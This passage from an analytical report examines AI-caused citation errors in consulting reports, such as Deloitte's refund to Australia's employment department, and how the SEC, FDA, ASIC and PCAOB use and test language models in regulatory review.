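| A real article by Terry Carney, with the wrong title, cited for a point about software design that it apparently did not support | Looking up the title for the first mistake; reading the article for the second |
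| A faulty summary of a Federal Court case, which news reports said included an invented quotation | Comparing the summary with the court's documents |

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, replied that Deloitte had apologised to DEWR for the errors but never told it that AI had caused them. Deloitte also acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

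Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the A$440,000 fee. Finance officials confirmed the refund at a Senate hearing in October, according to a press release from the Australian Greens, a political party, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

The department published a corrected version on 3 October. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes. News reports noted that the new version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, which could mislead readers about the cause. In its letter of 26 September, Deloitte said the AI disclosure it had added covered the agreed tool for technical work. The letter's list of changes included no disclosure about the use of AI on citations.

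Deloitte (2025) sent the department's head a formal apology on 14 October. In December, officials were reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved government supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another correction to the report on 3 February 2026, even though Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed a full review of the report in September.

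### Which check should have caught the errors

The person who used AI on the citations should have looked up every one before passing the text on. At three minutes each, looking up 150 references would take seven and a half hours, a small part of a A$440,000 project. Deloitte has not explained publicly why this didn't happen. One likely reason is that the task looked like formatting, which seems too minor to check. But completing a citation means supplying missing facts, such as a title or a page number, and a model may invent them, so a library catalogue would have been a better tool.

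Deloitte might have prevented the problem if it had followed its policy and told the department about this use, because someone might then have asked how the team would check the results. In an audit firm, a record of each tool's approved uses serves the same purpose, since approval to analyse code is not evidence of how well a model handles legal references.

A later reviewer with the right knowledge could also have found the errors. A specialist in welfare law might have known that Crawford had written no such books, while a technology partner would probably have needed to look them up. Reading the report carefully for sense would not have been enough, because the fabricated references matched the subject and had plausible page numbers. The department had the report for almost six weeks before publishing it and didn't find the errors either.

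Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That is plausible for the analysis of the computer code, which did not depend on law journals, but less convincing for passages that relied on the false or misdescribed sources. Rishniw told the firm that the errors risked undermining "the substance and credibility of the analysis".

### Later failures

In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported false citations in another Deloitte report, this time on health care for a Canadian province. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on the benefits of AI. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had found that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate, according to Moon (2026) in *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*. GPTZero benefits from such findings, but anyone can check whether a citation is real. eWeek's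 *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* describes similar questions about PwC's publications and notes that EY also withdrew a report.

KPMG already had a rule that staff using AI were expected to validate content and verify sources, according to a spokesperson quoted by Going Concern. Like Deloitte's disclosure policy, the rule did not prevent the failure. A firm could enforce it by refusing to publish a report until someone has recorded a link or a library entry for each source.

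Training can also fail when staff use AI to pass the tests. A KPMG partner in Australia, who was also a registered company auditor, faced a A$10,000 fine for using AI to answer a question in an internal test about AI. Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026) reported 28 cases of KPMG staff using AI to cheat on internal exams since the previous July. A firm that treats passed exams as evidence that its reviewers are competent needs to know whether they answered the questions themselves.

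None of these reports was a financial audit or a securities filing. Public cases of a language model causing an error in either are hard to find, but that is weak evidence that few have occurred. Rudge could check Deloitte's references because the government had published the report. Audit files are confidential, so an expert who would recognise a false reference in one may never see it. A company that corrects a filing may describe the error without naming the software that caused it.

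### What outsiders cannot verify

Investors can't learn from the firms' announcements whether a particular audit used an agent's output as evidence, which model version the agent ran, how many of its answers a person checked, or how many errors went undetected. The firms may not know all of this themselves, since the FRC found weak monitoring in its 2025 review.

Firms have some good reasons for keeping details private. The contracts used in testing may belong to clients, and a fraudster could exploit a published list of weaknesses. But a firm could publish the task, the number of test cases, the recall and the false positive rate without revealing the contracts or the weaknesses. It could also report what share of planted errors its reviewers catch.

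Until firms do, the people best placed to ask are inspectors, who can open the audit file, and the directors on the client's audit committee, who oversee the audit. For KPMG's expense agent, a committee could ask how many of the expenses the agent passed were then compared with the invoices by an auditor, and how many of those were wrong.

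## How regulators use language models on the filings they receive

Regulators have published very little about how often their AI tools make mistakes. Australia's securities regulator is an exception, but its test used a model that is now several generations old. In the United States, the SEC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have described what their tools are for without giving error rates.

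### Choosing, reading and asking

SEC staff decide which companies to review, how much of each filing to read, and what to ask. They do not give an opinion on a 10-K, whereas an auditor must reach one on each client's financial statements.

About 300 people review the disclosures of more than 7,400 companies, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025). They completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, or about 3,350 a year. If the required reviews were spread evenly over three years, about 2,470 a year would meet the legal minimum, leaving room for nearly 900 extra reviews a year, which staff call elective.

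A language model could help with any of the three decisions, but its mistakes would have different effects.

| Decision | If the model misses a problem | If the model raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies to review early | The problem may last until the next required review | Staff review a sound filing instead of a riskier one |
| How much of a filing to read | Nobody reads the faulty section, though the company counts as reviewed | Staff read a section they could have skipped |
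| What to ask | The problem stays in the filing without a comment | The company has to answer a baseless question |

The legal minimum ensures that every company is reviewed eventually, which limits the harm from choosing the wrong companies to review. It offers much less protection against choosing the wrong sections, because staff may review only the financial statements and related disclosures. A misleading account of a company's legal risks could therefore go unnoticed through several reviews.

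A model also needs to identify which problems are worth raising. Before sending a comment, staff consider whether more information would be material to understanding the company and to an investment decision. A tool that lists every vague sentence in a 10-K would leave staff to make most of those judgments themselves.

### What the SEC says about its own use

The SEC has used machine learning for years, as FedScoop reported, and has more recently moved into generative AI. In August 2025 the SEC (2025) created an AI task force under Valerie Szczepanik, its chief AI officer, and promised "trustworthy, effective, and mission enhancing" tools. The task force coordinates the agency's AI work, removes barriers to it and maintains governance, according to an SEC (2024) page last updated in October 2026.

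That page now calls the technology "super intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that an order of 29 September made this the federal government's preferred term for AI. The order probably also explains why the PCAOB's agenda uses the term for companies' and auditors' tools.

Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The SEC listed 28 in the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* and 60 in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2026) gives four examples from the 2025 list: comparing forms that request access to the SEC's online filing system, taking in comment letters more efficiently, tracing digital asset transactions, and answering plain-language questions about crypto market data.

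Slides by Gerig, citing the SEC's inventory, describe AI summaries of public comment letters. These are letters people send to the SEC about matters such as proposed rules, not the comment letters SEC staff send to companies about their filings. None of the four examples clearly involves a model reading a 10-K.

The inventory may also understate everyday use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office, lets agencies consolidate their reporting of certain widely used commercial AI. If a reviewer asks a general-purpose assistant to summarise a company's risk factors, that use might not have its own entry.

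SEC chairman Paul Atkins gave the clearest official statement about filing review in a speech on 4 March 2026. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, said the task force's work included tools "to review disclosures with greater speed and efficiency". He gave no figures for time saved or problems missed, so his statement describes an aim more than a result. Other tools would help staff choose firms to examine, detect misconduct and assess risks across the market.

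Atkins said that humans must be involved at every stage of the SEC's risk assessment programme, and that an enforcement action cannot be based solely on an algorithm's detection of possible misconduct. He reasoned that an algorithm may find an anomaly but does not weigh credibility or assess intent. He was speaking for himself, not the Commission, so the speech is not a binding rule.

His limit also applies only to enforcement, which most filing reviews never reach. It would not stop staff from sending a company a question that a model wrote. Even in enforcement, "not the sole basis" could mean little if an investigator simply agreed with the model's output. The limit would offer more protection if the investigator had to find separate evidence, such as the contract behind a suspicious sale.

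### Plans for checking the tools

*OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, September 2025) sets out how the SEC would follow government-wide rules on AI. SEC staff already had access to several language models in secure computing environments. The plan says the SEC vets and evaluates its tools on an ongoing basis, but it does not describe the evaluations or give any results.

Much of the rest was still to come:

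- Szczepanik was drafting a risk management framework for the whole agency, including guidance on generative AI. In the meantime, staff had guidance and training on particular uses.
- The SEC planned to develop a process for documenting and validating the minimum safeguards that apply to "high-impact" AI.
- It planned to evaluate whether its controls would keep high-impact AI that lacked those safeguards out of use.
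- Each division would certify every year that its list of AI uses was complete.

The SEC may have finished some of this since. Its October 2026 page still presents the 2025 plan as its current one.

The SEC buys many of its tools from commercial suppliers and may not have access to their code or model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Audit firms have the same problem. The SEC can still test a tool well by running it on old filings and comparing the questions it generates with those that staff asked.

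Three consultants at Cornerstone Research, which advises on securities disputes, made a similar argument in Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026). They warned that false positives could overwhelm investigators and that false negatives could create a false sense of security, and they wanted the SEC to validate outputs before they trigger formal investigative steps. They described error rates as high but cited no measurements. Their main example was sorting the more than 45,000 tips and complaints the SEC receives each year. Ranking a genuine whistleblower's letter last could do more harm than skipping a 10-K, because the law requires the SEC to review a company's filings at least once every three years but doesn't guarantee the letter a second look.

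### What the Inspector General's audit found

The Inspector General's August 2025 audit, which examined people's decisions rather than AI, is the best public evidence on whether the SEC has the records it would need to test a model. Many of those records were missing for annual reports.

By law, the SEC must consider six factors when it schedules elective reviews. They include a company's size, large swings in its share price and whether it has had to correct its past results. The division's guidance had been in draft since May 2017 and covered only size. It did not define "significant volatility", for example, so two reviewers could disagree about whether the same share price swings counted.

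The auditors tested 43 reviews of annual reports across nine industry offices. Only one office consistently recorded the risk factors behind its elective reviews. Staff recorded the scope of about 40% of the reviews, and those who did so cited different parts of the policy. The auditors chose the sample by judgment, so the 40% may not hold for all 6,695 reviews. They found no similar gaps in their sample of transactional filings, such as those for share sales or mergers.

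The division met its legal duty to review every company. Its leaders also told the auditors that the managers who select filings have long experience. That experience may lead to good choices, but it doesn't help anyone teach a new employee or a model how to choose. By 2025 the problem was becoming more urgent, because 27 of the division's 299 reviewers and managers had left or agreed to leave since February, and more than a third of the staff had been eligible to retire.

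Suppose the SEC trained a model to select companies for review by showing it which ones staff had chosen before, but not why. The model might learn that staff often reviewed large technology companies, but not that they did so because of a particular change in accounting rules. It would then keep selecting those companies after that reason no longer applied.

The required reviews are a better test of such a model because they include companies that it would have passed over. Suppose it rates 200 of the companies due for a required review as high risk and 1,000 as low risk. Staff review all 1,200 without seeing the ratings, and find disclosure problems at 60 of the high-risk companies and 40 of the low-risk ones. The model's recall is then 60%, because it rated as high risk 60 of the 100 companies where staff found problems. But if staff read only the financial statements, a company with misleading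 risk factors would count as clean. To interpret the result, the SEC therefore needs to know the scope of each review, which staff had often failed to record.

Management agreed to require staff to record why they choose a company for elective review, and planned to finish by February 2026. It agreed only to assess whether staff still need to set a scope for each review, and then to update its policies. If the SEC wants to use those reviews to test a model, it should record which sections staff read, whatever it decides about scope.

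### What reviewers thought AI could do

In December 2022 a contractor recommended using machine learning and AI in allocating filings to staff, screening registration statements from companies that had filed before, and documenting reviews of annual reports. Many of the contractor's recommendations were still under consideration in June 2025, though staff said they had taken some steps.

The Inspector General also surveyed the reviewers. Of the 109 who answered, 24 thought that all or part of the filing process could be automated, and the rest disagreed or did not know. But when asked for more detail, 49 of 91 people gave examples of what software might do, such as determining a filer's status, searching the SEC's systems for relevant information and calculating financial ratios. Some of them may have been reluctant to agree at first because of the word "automated".

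These are sensible places to start because the results are easy to check. Staff insisted that tasks needing professional judgment should stay with people. Only about 40% of invited staff answered the survey, so it is weak evidence of what the whole division thinks.

### The FDA's Elsa

The FDA decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. Its reviewers read applications that can run to many thousands of pages and include clinical trial results. Unlike a 10-K, a new drug application needs approval, so reviewers can keep a useful treatment from patients by objecting mistakenly or expose them to a dangerous one by missing a problem.

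In June 2025 the FDA gave all its staff access to Elsa, an assistant built on a language model. The agency said Elsa could summarise adverse events (harm reported in people taking a drug), compare drug labels and write computer code. It also said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and to identify sites for inspection. Elsa runs in a secure government cloud, and the FDA said the model had not been trained on data submitted by drug companies.

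The following month, CNN reported, based on interviews with current and former FDA officials, that Elsa had made up studies and misrepresented real research. Employees also said it could not open many of the documents they needed, including companies' submissions. That would have made it of little use for reviewing drugs, even if its answers were accurate.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told CNN that he had not heard those concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate, like other language models. The health department, which oversees the FDA, complained that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on people who had not used the current version.

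Neither account included an error rate. A few interviews can show that a fault exists but not how common it is, and the department's reply did not include test results that would have shown this. Making the tool optional doesn't solve the problem, because the staff who choose to use it may be those who trust it most.

In December 2025 the FDA said more than 70% of its staff had used Elsa voluntarily. It also introduced agentic tools for multi-step work, including inspections and reviews of products before approval, and said people would oversee them. An early check would matter here too, for example to catch a patient group missing from an agent's first table of adverse events.

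### Australia's test of AI summaries

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) ran its test with Amazon Web Services in January and February 2024, using five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consulting firms. These weren't company filings, but the task was similar to some filing reviews because it involved finding the passages that matter to the regulator in a long document and summarising them with page references.

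ASIC and Amazon tried several models and chose the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The model and ASIC staff summarised the same submissions under similar instructions. Five assessors then scored the summaries without being told that a machine had written some of them. They judged each summary's coherence and length, and how well it covered mentions of ASIC, recommendations, and calls for more regulation.

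The human summaries scored 81% and the AI summaries 47%, and people did better on every submission. The assessors found that the AI summaries missed nuance and context, left out relevant points and sometimes included wrong or irrelevant ones. They thought such summaries might create extra work, because someone would have to check them against the originals.

These percentages are scores on a marking scheme, so 47% does not mean that about half the statements were wrong. Five documents is also a very small sample, and three of the assessors said they had suspected that AI was involved, which may have affected their marks. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, could take in only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so it could not read a long submission in one go. Current models can read far more and write much better summaries, so the scores are almost no guide to how well they would perform.

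ASIC's design is still worth copying because people and the model did the same task, and the assessors weren't told which had written each summary. That is a fairer comparison than asking staff whether they like a tool. The SEC could repeat the trial with a current model and a larger set of documents, using 10-Ks. It should also record how long staff take to check each AI summary.

### The PCAOB asks how it should use AI

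The PCAOB reviews the work of audit firms, so most of its evidence comes from audit files rather than company filings. On 31 March 2026 it asked the public for input on its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB seeks input on its strategic priorities* (2026). One question was how the board should use technology, including AI, to protect investors. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting* (2026) gave the deadline for replies as 15 May.

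The board received 71 letters, many of them about the use of AI by others. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) described dozens of letters that listed AI and private equity's growing role in accounting as top priorities. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback* reported that the resulting draft includes an objective to develop the board's own "technology, data and artificial intelligence capabilities". This broad objective does not specify which decisions a model would support.

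The audit firm Grant Thornton more specifically encouraged the board to consider new technology and firms' own quality control systems when choosing which audits to inspect. This could direct inspectors to riskier audits, but it depends on what firms record. A firm that looks hard for its mistakes will have more of them on file than one that barely looks, and a model could wrongly rate the second firm as safer. The FRC found that large UK firms did little to monitor their tools, which suggests that this is a real danger.

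The PCAOB already selects some audits for inspection at random. If it adopts a selection model, it should continue these random inspections, because they would show what the model misses.

### How a company can object

Companies and audit firms already have ways to dispute a regulator's findings. These apply whether or not the regulator used a language model, though none was designed for AI.

| Regulator | Accuracy figures published | Human role described | How to object |
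|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | None in its 2025 plan, its web page or Atkins's speech | People at every stage of risk assessment; no enforcement based solely on an algorithm | Answer the comment, or ask the division to reconsider it |
| FDA | None in its announcements about Elsa | Optional use, with human oversight | Appeal to a more senior official through formal dispute resolution |
| ASIC | 47% for AI and 81% for people in the 2024 test | Staff would need to check summaries against the originals | The test led to no decision about a company |
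| PCAOB | None; its plans are at an early stage | Not yet described | Respond to the draft inspection report, then ask the SEC to review disputed findings |

A company can usually answer a regulator's question without knowing whether a model wrote it. Suppose the SEC asks why a company is relying on a credit line that expires in June 2027. If the company has extended the line, it can point to the amendment, whether a person or a model overlooked it. Regulators can make their questions easier to answer by citing the exact passage behind each one.

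Companies find it harder to object to a decision when the reasoning is hidden. The SEC keeps most of its selection criteria secret so that companies can't avoid review, and a company cannot appeal its selection. That seems acceptable for a review, which may end without a comment, but it would be much less acceptable for a formal accusation of fraud, where the company should be able to see and test the evidence.

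OMB's government-wide memorandum on AI makes a similar distinction, requiring human oversight and a way to appeal when AI is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing to approve a drug might qualify if reviewers relied mainly on a model. A question in an SEC comment letter probably would not, because the company can answer it before anything else happens.

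Objections from companies will also reveal only the mistakes that count against their products. If Elsa cited a nonexistent study as evidence that a drug damages the liver, the company would look for the study and report that it does not exist. The company might never see a made-up study suggesting that the drug is safe, and would have little reason to complain if it did. A regulator that counted complaints could therefore conclude that its tool was accurate while the tool was missing serious problems.
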